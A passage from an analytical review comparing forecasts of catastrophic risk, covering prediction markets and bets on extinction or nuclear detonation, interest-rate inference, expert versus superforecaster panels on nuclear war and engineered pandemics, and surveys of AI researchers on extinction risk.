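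Even a small shortfall in interest adds up over the life of an extinction contract. If a trader could get 4% elsewhere and an exchange paid 3.25% on a contract running until 2100, "no" would be worth buying only when "yes" rose above about 42%. If the exchange paid the full 4%, "no" would beat saving at any price below a dollar. Even traders who privately feared extinction would then buy "no", until "yes" was close to zero. Paying full interest therefore compensates traders for the wait, but the price is still distorted because nobody can collect on "yes".

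### Bets on a nuclear detonation

In early March 2026, during a conflict involving Iran, Polymarket listed a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by the end of March, by the end of June or before 2027. It removed the contract after a public backlash. HODL FM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market* reports that Polymarket had just promoted odds of 22% for a detonation before the end of the year. Reported trading ranges from at least $650,000 (The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash*, 2026) to close to $1 million (404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*).

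Earlier versions ran to their deadlines. According to AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash*, the 2023 contract traded as high as 19% and the 2025 contract near 12%, and all of them resolved "no". HODL FM reports trading volumes of nearly $700,000 and over $1.7 million, respectively. Both sources are small crypto news sites, and 404 Media reports that Polymarket removed its own record of the 2026 contract, so the prices are hard to check.

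These contracts suffer much less from both faults because a single nuclear explosion would leave most traders alive, the exchange probably open and the dollar still valuable. The exception is a war large enough to destroy the financial system. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* adds that traders who are more likely than others to survive a nuclear war should value "yes" more highly, but can't fully act on this while the payout is in US dollars.

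The wait is also short. At 4% interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2026 was worth about 97 cents in early March, so the delay alone could sustain a "yes" price of only about 3%. With "yes" at 22%, a trader who thought the real chance was 2% had a strong reason to correct the price, because they could have bought "no" at 78 cents and expected 98 cents ten months later, a return of about 26%.

The 22% figure may still have been inaccurate. 404 Media reports that the contract was up for only a few hours, which left traders little time to correct the price. Some buyers may also have wanted insurance and been willing to overpay for it.

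No platform or panel seems to have published a forecast of the same event with the same deadline. The XPT's nuclear experts, for example, estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. A cruder check is to compare the 22% with the historical record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a standard rule for events that haven't happened in n years, 1/(n + 2), gives about 1.2% a year. The 22% was nearly twenty times that, but a war was under way and the contract's title might also cover a test explosion.

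According to The Block, Polymarket's critics also complain that people with secret military information could profit from such bets. Those trades would make the price more accurate, as forecasters want, but accuracy was not the critics' concern. AlienWP says the American regulator is considering rules that could ban contracts on war and terrorism from regulated exchanges.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

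A pessimist can still benefit from a bet on the end of the world if they are paid up front. The economist Bryan Caplan described such a bet on Econlib in January 2017. He paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030.

The probability this implies depends on the interest rate. If r is the yearly real interest rate (the rate after inflation), both sides break even when the chance of the world ending by 2030 is

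q = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

At a real interest rate of 2%, the break-even risk q is 35%, so the bet suits Yudkowsky if he thinks the risk is higher than that and Caplan if he thinks it is lower. At 4%, q falls to 17%, and at 5.5% it reaches zero. Caplan called the wager mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. In a comment on his post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan.

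A bet on extinction differs very little from a loan, which makes it a poor way to measure beliefs. In the discussion of a later €10,000 bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a commenter argued that Colbourn had made a bad deal even given his own beliefs. Colbourn wanted the money for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. The commenter thought it would have been strictly better for him to borrow €10,000, donate it and repay about €15,000 four years later. Anyone who can borrow on such terms has no financial reason to bet, whatever they think of the risk.

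Repayment is also a problem. A pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it, while one who keeps it safe gains almost nothing. Tyler Cowen, another economist, has argued that sincere pessimists should take on debt. Scrooge McDuck replies that heavy borrowing is unwise even for people who expect AI to arrive soon, because it would leave them badly off if they were wrong. Not borrowing is therefore weak evidence that a pessimist is insincere.

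The economist Robin Hanson has proposed trading tickets to refuges, which would be useful during a disaster when money might not be. Their price should rise as people become more worried. But a ticket is worth nothing in a disaster that no refuge can withstand, and its price would also depend on how good the refuge was. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* doubts more broadly that cleverer contracts will help much, because people are so irrational about existential risks and markets can do so little to discipline them.

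### Asking experts in 2100

Another kind of market pays survivors according to what experts later conclude about the risk. One example, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, stood at 38%, with 17 traders. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100, asking what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Traders who think the risk is high can therefore win even if the catastrophe never happens.

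Manifold's market *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* our survival has a similar design and had attracted three traders. Its panel would describe the odds of surviving from 2024 to 2100 with a Beta distribution, a curve over possible probabilities whose width shows how sure the panel is. The creator calls the market a proof of concept.

People who survive a risk may be poor judges of how large it was. One trader predicted that hindsight bias would be "enormous", and added that if advanced AI does lead to doom, a poll can take place only in a world that never built it, which would affect who is there to answer. Another replied that people have managed to judge the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without so much bias. That example is encouraging, but the crisis is easier to judge because historians can study how close it came to war. If nobody has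 built a superintelligence by 2100, the experts may know little more about its dangers than people do now.

The design also does not shorten the delay. The poll is in 2100, so a dollar won on a correct trade is still worth about 6 cents today.

### Inferring the risk from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish avoid special contracts altogether and look at bond markets, where investors already have trillions of dollars at stake. If people expected AI to make them much richer, they would have less reason to save. If they expected AI to kill them, they would also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders would demand higher real interest rates. In simplified form,

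r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

The academic paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops an earlier argument based on real interest rates, which were low at the time on loans of 30 to 50 years. According to that argument, either transformative AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

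Critics question both halves of the reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought goods that nobody can buy today, such as a much longer life, people might save more now to afford them later. People who fear extinction may also keep their savings, since they could reasonably plan for futures in which they survive.

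Even if the theory is right, it is little help in judging which forum has the better forecast. Spread evenly over the years, Manifold's 14% chance of extinction by 2100 is a yearly risk of about 0.2%, which would raise interest rates by about 0.2 percentage points. The superforecasters' 0.38% would raise them by about 0.005 points. A slightly different growth forecast would hide either effect, so rates can't show which of the two forecasts investors share. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add nearly 7 points, so low rates are evidence that investors don't expect anything so drastic.

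## Expert panels on nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics can help test whether the gap between experts and superforecasters is specific to AI. Specialists have studied both for much longer than AI risk. If the gap came only from the novelty of AI, or from the kind of person who chooses to work on it, the two groups should agree much more closely on these older dangers.

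Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked experts and superforecasters how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

### Ten million deaths by 2045

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this study with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works on nuclear risk. The experts needed at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024.

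| Group | People | Median | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' estimates differed from one another more than the experts' median differed from the superforecasters'. About a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, which is no higher than the typical superforecaster's estimate.

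Participants with high forecasts wrote about tension between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to new countries, new military technology and the decay of arms control treaties. Those with low forecasts pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that leaders mostly act rationally and fear retaliation, and that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities. Williams and colleagues sorted these reasons by the size of the forecast, not by profession, so the reasons explain why some people worry more than others but not directly why experts worry more than superforecasters. The two groups didn't differ significantly when they chose between short statements about whether deterrence is fragile or whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation.

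The numbers are more revealing than the statements. Participants gave the probability of various events by 2030 and said how much each would change their forecast of catastrophe. Multiplying each group's median forecast by its median change gives a rough forecast for a world in which the event has happened:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: experts | Chance: superforecasters | Catastrophe if it happens: experts | Catastrophe if it happens: superforecasters |
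|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 | 5% | 1.8% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| A country deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon (not a test) | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 6.7% |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters mostly thought these events less likely than the experts did, though the differences are often small. The groups differ much more about what would follow, so most of the gap seems to come from beliefs about whether a crisis would escalate. Even if Russian and American forces were killing each other, the superforecasters would put the risk of catastrophe by 2045 at only about 3%, which is lower than the experts' estimate today. These products are approximate, and only 11 superforecasters answered the Taiwan question, but the same pattern appears in nearly every row.

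The groups were closer on how to reduce the risk. Both favoured a secure crisis line between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. For "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways its own systems might cause a launch by mistake, the figures were 20% and 10%. The experts thought adopting all six general policies in the survey would cut the risk by 50%, and the superforecasters thought it would cut it by 42%. Because the superforecasters started from a lower estimate of the risk, the median reduction they expected was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the experts. Experts also thought governments were more likely to adopt the policies, so general pessimism doesn't explain their higher forecasts.

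Reciprocal scoring doesn't clearly favour either side. Superforecasters predicted the experts' median forecast of catastrophe better than the experts did, but experts were better at predicting other experts' forecasts of events by 2030. The experts who were worst at predicting the catastrophe median had a median forecast of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for those who were best at it. As in the XPT, the most worried people may have assumed that others shared their views. But the experts who best predicted others' forecasts of the 2030 events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

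### A nuclear strike on London

An exchange from spring 2022 shows the disagreement about escalation in more detail. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) tried to work out whether people should leave London. Five of its members and three other forecasters with good records estimated the risk that someone staying in the city would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They split it into four links:

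P(death) = P(Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire) × P(London is hit, given that) × P(informed people fail to leave in time) × share of people in the city who die.

With their pooled figures this is

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%,

or about 24 chances in a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that amounts to an expected loss of about ten hours, which the forecasters judged too little to justify evacuating.

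J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America who had worked on the New START arms treaty in the US Senate, published a critique in which his own figures gave a result of 0.037%, about 15 times as high. The last column of the table below gives each link's share of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

| Link | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 | 16% |
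| London is hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 | 47% |
| Informed people fail to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 | 37% |
| Share who die | 78% | 78% | 1 | 0% |

Much of Scoblic's critique is about the risk of a nuclear war starting, although that step contributes least to the gap between his forecast and Samotsvety's. Samotsvety had argued that the risk was lower than older estimates suggested because the two sides had new ways to calm a crisis. Scoblic replied that their example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963, and that several arms control treaties had since collapsed. He preferred to start from the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO, since the two sides have a long history of nearly fighting. He gave such a war a 5% chance within a year and a 25% chance of turning nuclear, which makes the risk of nuclear war about 0.10% a month.

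The two sides disagree most about how likely London is to be hit once a nuclear war starts. Scoblic thought Samotsvety's 18% was far too confident, because strategists have argued since the beginning of the Cold War about whether anyone can control a nuclear war. Russian doctrine also includes strikes on "administrative and political centers", and London is the capital of a nuclear power. Scoblic considered 50% a reasonable starting point, then raised it to 65%, partly because attacks make people want revenge and leaders would have little time to think.

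Samotsvety replied that an open question doesn't have to start at 50%. A nuclear exchange could be a single accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread to cities such as London. Samotsvety argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each outcome 25%, then lower the last one because both sides would want to avoid it. Scoblic objected that this depends on how you divide the outcomes. You could make escalation look as unlikely as you wanted by counting containment on one battlefield, in one region and in one country separately. He is right that counting outcomes can't settle the matter, but his objection applies equally to his own starting point of 50%, which treats escalation and containment as two equally likely outcomes.

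Some of the difference over evacuation came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun, when the roads would be full. Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave at an earlier warning sign, and Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance. Using Samotsvety's 25% for this link would reduce his total to about 0.013%, which is still five or six times theirs. Another misunderstanding almost made them disagree about the share of people who would die. Scoblic first thought the question was about one small "tactical" weapon, which he expected to kill about 8% of people in central London. When Samotsvety explained that they also meant larger weapons, he accepted 78%.

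Samotsvety also corrected an earlier analysis by the researcher Luisa Rodríguez, which had put the risk of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia at 0.38% a year by taking an ordinary mean of several estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his forecast "a bit", though the 0.38% doesn't appear in his final chain of probabilities. Samotsvety thought that this correction and the one about evacuation together explained the tenfold difference. But neither affects the London link, which on its own would make Scoblic's forecast 3.6 times as high as Samotsvety's.

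How the forecasts were pooled made nearly as much difference as expertise. Samotsvety's headline figure of 24 in a million leaves out the highest and lowest of the eight forecasts. Including them lowers it to 3.1 in a million, because the group used the geometric mean of odds, which a single tiny forecast can pull down sharply. The eight forecasters have excellent records, but the extremes Samotsvety published, 0.0001 and 112.5 in a million, are about six orders of magnitude apart. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) puts the spread at seven.

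A forecaster's doubts about their own answer can also raise it. In the comments under *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts March 2022* (2022), the online-forum version of the forecast, Eli Lifland, one of the eight, thought there was roughly a 25% chance that the group's figure was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another commenter pointed out that these doubts should dominate the estimate. If X is the published figure, the expected risk is

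0.75X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X = 7.75X.

Lifland then decided he had been underconfident and cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%. He still thought his estimate should roughly double. So two people with the same beliefs could publish quite different numbers if one reported a best guess and the other averaged over the ways that guess might be wrong.

Samotsvety's forecasters didn't dismiss nuclear danger in general. In October 2022 they gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, but only about a 0.02% chance of a nuclear strike on London within one to three months (Samotsvety 2022). At a constant rate, the London risk would be at most 0.24% a year, which implies they expected no more than about one in 65 nuclear attacks on Ukraine to lead to an attack on London. Like the superforecasters in the 2024 study, they were much more confident that a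 nuclear crisis would stay limited than that none would begin.

### Epidemics caused by people

Experts and skilled generalists agree much more closely about human-caused epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

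Participants then assumed that language models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. If a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the generalists' results as "similar". It gives no separate figure for them, but it reports no gap like the one in the nuclear study.

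The experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A smaller exercise also found agreement. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI helped many more science students make dangerous pathogens. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report, and GovAI says they arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

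This agreement is surprising because experts and superforecasters in the XPT clearly disagreed about biological risk. The experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4%. A shorter deadline doesn't explain the agreement, since the two groups' XPT forecasts for 2030 differed almost fivefold.

The experts in the 2025 study may have been less worried than the XPT's experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts the XPT experts' forecasts for 2030 into a yearly risk of 0.18%. The 2025 experts' 0.3% is less than twice as high, even though the event they were forecasting requires only about one eight-hundredth as many deaths. The institute had recruited some of them from leading molecular biology laboratories, and 17% reported expertise in laboratory biology but not in biosecurity.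 Such people are less likely to have chosen their career out of fear of a catastrophe. The generalists may also have been more worried than the XPT's superforecasters, so the recruitment of experts is only a possible explanation.

Both groups in the 2025 study underestimated AI. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. That should have moved forecasts towards 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The sample was different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result, but people may also overestimate how much news will change their minds.

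The survey by Parry and colleagues also tested how well people understood the danger. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind needed to rebuild a virus. Some had language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Before seeing the results, respondents predicted how many would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Language models and internet |
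|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do, even without AI. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners. With only 17 virologists, though, the difference between their predictions and everyone else's wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065 for the group with language models).

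Misjudging the trial did little to inflate forecasts of an outbreak. The most accurate fifth of respondents gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% overall. When respondents learned the results three months later, the median fell only to 0.2%.

### Do experts exaggerate the risks in their own field?

| Risk | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills 10% of humanity by 2100 (XPT) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
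| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million by 2045 (2024 study) | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 (XPT) | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Nuclear weapons cut the population by 10% by 2100 (XPT) | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 in 2028 (2025 study) | 0.3% | similar | about 1 |

A gap is therefore common across these risks, but AI has the widest one in the table. The two XPT rows with a 10% threshold give the fairest comparison, and in those rows the ratio for AI is nearly three times the ratio for nuclear war. The XPT's ratios for extinction were much closer, at about 8 for AI and 7 for nuclear war.

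The ratios from different studies are less comparable. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of the world's population by 2050. Two years later, a different group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2045 of a nuclear catastrophe with a death threshold about one-eightieth as high. The five-year difference in deadlines is too small to explain why the event requiring fewer deaths got the lower forecast. If superforecasters' answers can vary this much between studies, the change in the nuclear ratio from 2 to 5 may not mean much.

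The nuclear study includes a direct test of whether specialists exaggerate the danger they know best. Participants chose one region to answer questions about, and everyone estimated which conflict would most likely cause a catastrophe. Experts who chose the Korean Peninsula gave it a 28% share of the risk, compared with 20% from other experts. The differences were smaller and not statistically significant for Russia and NATO or for China and the US, and there was none for India and Pakistan. Experts with more years in the field also didn't give significantly higher forecasts of catastrophe, as they might if the work itself made people pessimistic. These tests compare experts only with other experts, so they can't rule out that the whole profession attracts worried people.

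But if it does, its members are still less worried than the public, whose median was 10%. The public sample came from people who had joined the institute's earlier studies, often through advertisements aimed at those interested in world news, so it may not represent everyone. Williams and colleagues describe a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, slightly below the 30% from 23 non-experts who followed current affairs.

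On nuclear war, superforecasters are the outliers. They may be right, but they earned their records mostly on short-range questions, and tense situations usually change little over a few months. Forecasters who learned on such questions might be too confident that a nuclear crisis would not escalate.

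## Surveys of AI experts from 2023 to 2026

The nuclear study required its experts to have years of relevant experience, but survey organisers have used "AI expert" more loosely, to include machine-learning researchers who have published papers, economists, policy analysts and risk staff at financial companies. Forecasts from some of these groups differ by far more than those of experts and superforecasters did in the XPT. In late 2025, one set of AI experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A few months later, another set put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about seventy times lower.

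### Four questions about nearly the same outcome

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, tried to email everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. They offered each person $50, after a trial showed that payment brought in more replies. They also kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to open the survey. They found no large bias in who answered, but their checks can't reveal much about the views of the 85% who didn't.

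Respondents saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random:

| Possible cause | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

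Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use AI to kill everyone deliberately. The second probability in the table should therefore be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey produced the same pair of medians. Respondents may have given higher probabilities when the question described how the disaster would happen because that made it easier to imagine.

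The medians exaggerate this effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. The means differ by about a fifth.

Adding a deadline of 100 years made even less difference. The respondents may have expected nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or may not have thought much about the deadline. The sceptics in the 2023 debate study, who had weeks to consider a similar question, put most of the risk after 2100.

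Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%. If anything, this figure should be higher than those from the three extinction questions, because the fourth question assumes very powerful AI and covers other terrible outcomes besides extinction. Yet largely the same people gave a mean of about 16.6% across those three questions. Having to assign probability to good outcomes seems to have lowered their estimates of bad ones. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

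According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey all said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, which people could survive. The 5% figure was also the median, while the mean was 16% because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

Answers about timing were just as sensitive to wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability by a given year. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away using the first method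 and 34 years away using the second. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to any one question may not be an accurate guide.

### The 2024 survey, published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024, after rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *FAQ* and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results did not appear until September 2026. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of them after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake.

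The median answer to the broad extinction question rose from 5% to 10% in a year, a change no larger than the difference between two wordings in 2023. The mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%.

Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Such disagreement isn't unusual for this kind of question. Even after decades of research on nuclear war, the middle half of the nuclear experts' forecasts ran from 1% to 18.5%.

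AI Impacts thinks its survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which it took its list of people to invite. It doesn't know whether more responses from them would have raised or lowered the median.

How worried AI researchers appear also depends on whether they are asked for a probability or a level of concern. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents across all three wordings combined gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. But only 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. Portfolio also describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and just 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone can think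 there is a 10% chance of disaster and still be more concerned about false information.

Attitudes to slowing AI progress are similarly hard to compare. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted between the surveys, but supporting a policy is also different from saying which pace would make you most optimistic.

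### Percentages and odds

Changing the answer format can affect estimates far more than changing the question. In a side survey for the XPT, college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction. The median was 5% when they gave percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

Asking for percentages may raise estimates. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible might write 1% because it is the smallest whole number available, without believing the chance is as high as 1 in 100. Odds make it easy to write a much smaller number, and the examples show what such numbers mean.

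The lower answer isn't necessarily better. The XPT's experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000 by 2100. The public's estimate for all causes, 1 in 15 million, is about 600 times smaller. People who have just read about very rare events may anchor on those odds, just as people answering in percentages anchor on whole numbers. The organisers introduced odds and examples together, so the result doesn't show which did more to lower the estimates.

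Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers could show some of the same effect, but they think training in mathematics may protect them. They also point out that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates, so examples of other risks seem unlikely to lower those estimates drastically. This second argument is weaker, because a person can think about a danger for years without ever having to decide whether its probability is 1% or 0.001%.

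### Who answers

Different groups can also give very different answers to almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that adapted the AI Impacts question for people attending a public event at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times the 2023 researchers' median. The most obvious difference is that the audience had chosen to come, but the survey also used slightly different wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later.

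Experts choose whether to answer survey questions. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Published medians usually leave out this last group because they can include only people willing to give a number.

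Some sampling choices matter much less. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the other respondents that year. Opinions varied more with how much a researcher had thought about AI risk, though, as with Field's survey, it isn't clear whether the thinking or the worrying came first.

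### A catastrophe that costs $100 billion

The 21.5% at the start of this section comes from the MIT Delphi study. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy violations to weapons. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts distributed probability across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The panel members listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include university professors, government policymakers, staff at the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risks at banks and other large companies.

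The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They rated "dangerous capabilities" highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. They gave power centralisation 18% and false information 12.8%.

These numbers are less surprising given that the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The money threshold is much easier to reach. AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, and at that rate $100 billion is equivalent to only about 45,000 deaths.

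Ordinary crime could come close to the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion over five years. Americans told the FBI they lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Filling in the missing years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for three-fifths of that, reported crime in the US alone would meet the threshold, even if no one died.

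Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure, and that the thresholds might not be equally severe. Irreversible authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

Three other features of the study make its headline hard to compare with a forecast from LEAP or the XPT:

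- The headline assumes that governments and companies take no further measures aimed specifically at AI risk. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures instead, dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. All 24 remained at 5% or more.
- The published probabilities are means. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean for extinction was three times the median, because some people gave very high answers. If the Delphi panel was similarly lopsided, many of the 18 risks would fall below 10% on a median.
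- The risks overlap. If they were independent, 18 risks of 10% would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues explicitly reject that reading, since the experts never estimated a combined probability and one disaster could belong to several categories.

The study offers a little evidence that specialists did not exaggerate the risks they work on, even though each expert rated only those. All the experts, whatever their field, also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in that list but twentieth in the specialists' ratings of severity. At least for that risk, the specialists seem to have been less worried than the other experts.

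Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. They reasonably attribute the difference to the tournaments' higher death threshold. They also write that the XPT's forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that figure was the median for the AI experts only.

### LEAP's panel and its catastrophe forecasts

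LEAP's organisers chose experts policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. The organisers weight the public's answers to match the American population.

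The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Where the answer was a quantity, such as the amount of electricity that AI will use, they gave low, middle and high estimates. Murphy and colleagues used these estimates to separate disagreement among the experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and found that the two accounted for about equal shares of the total variation.

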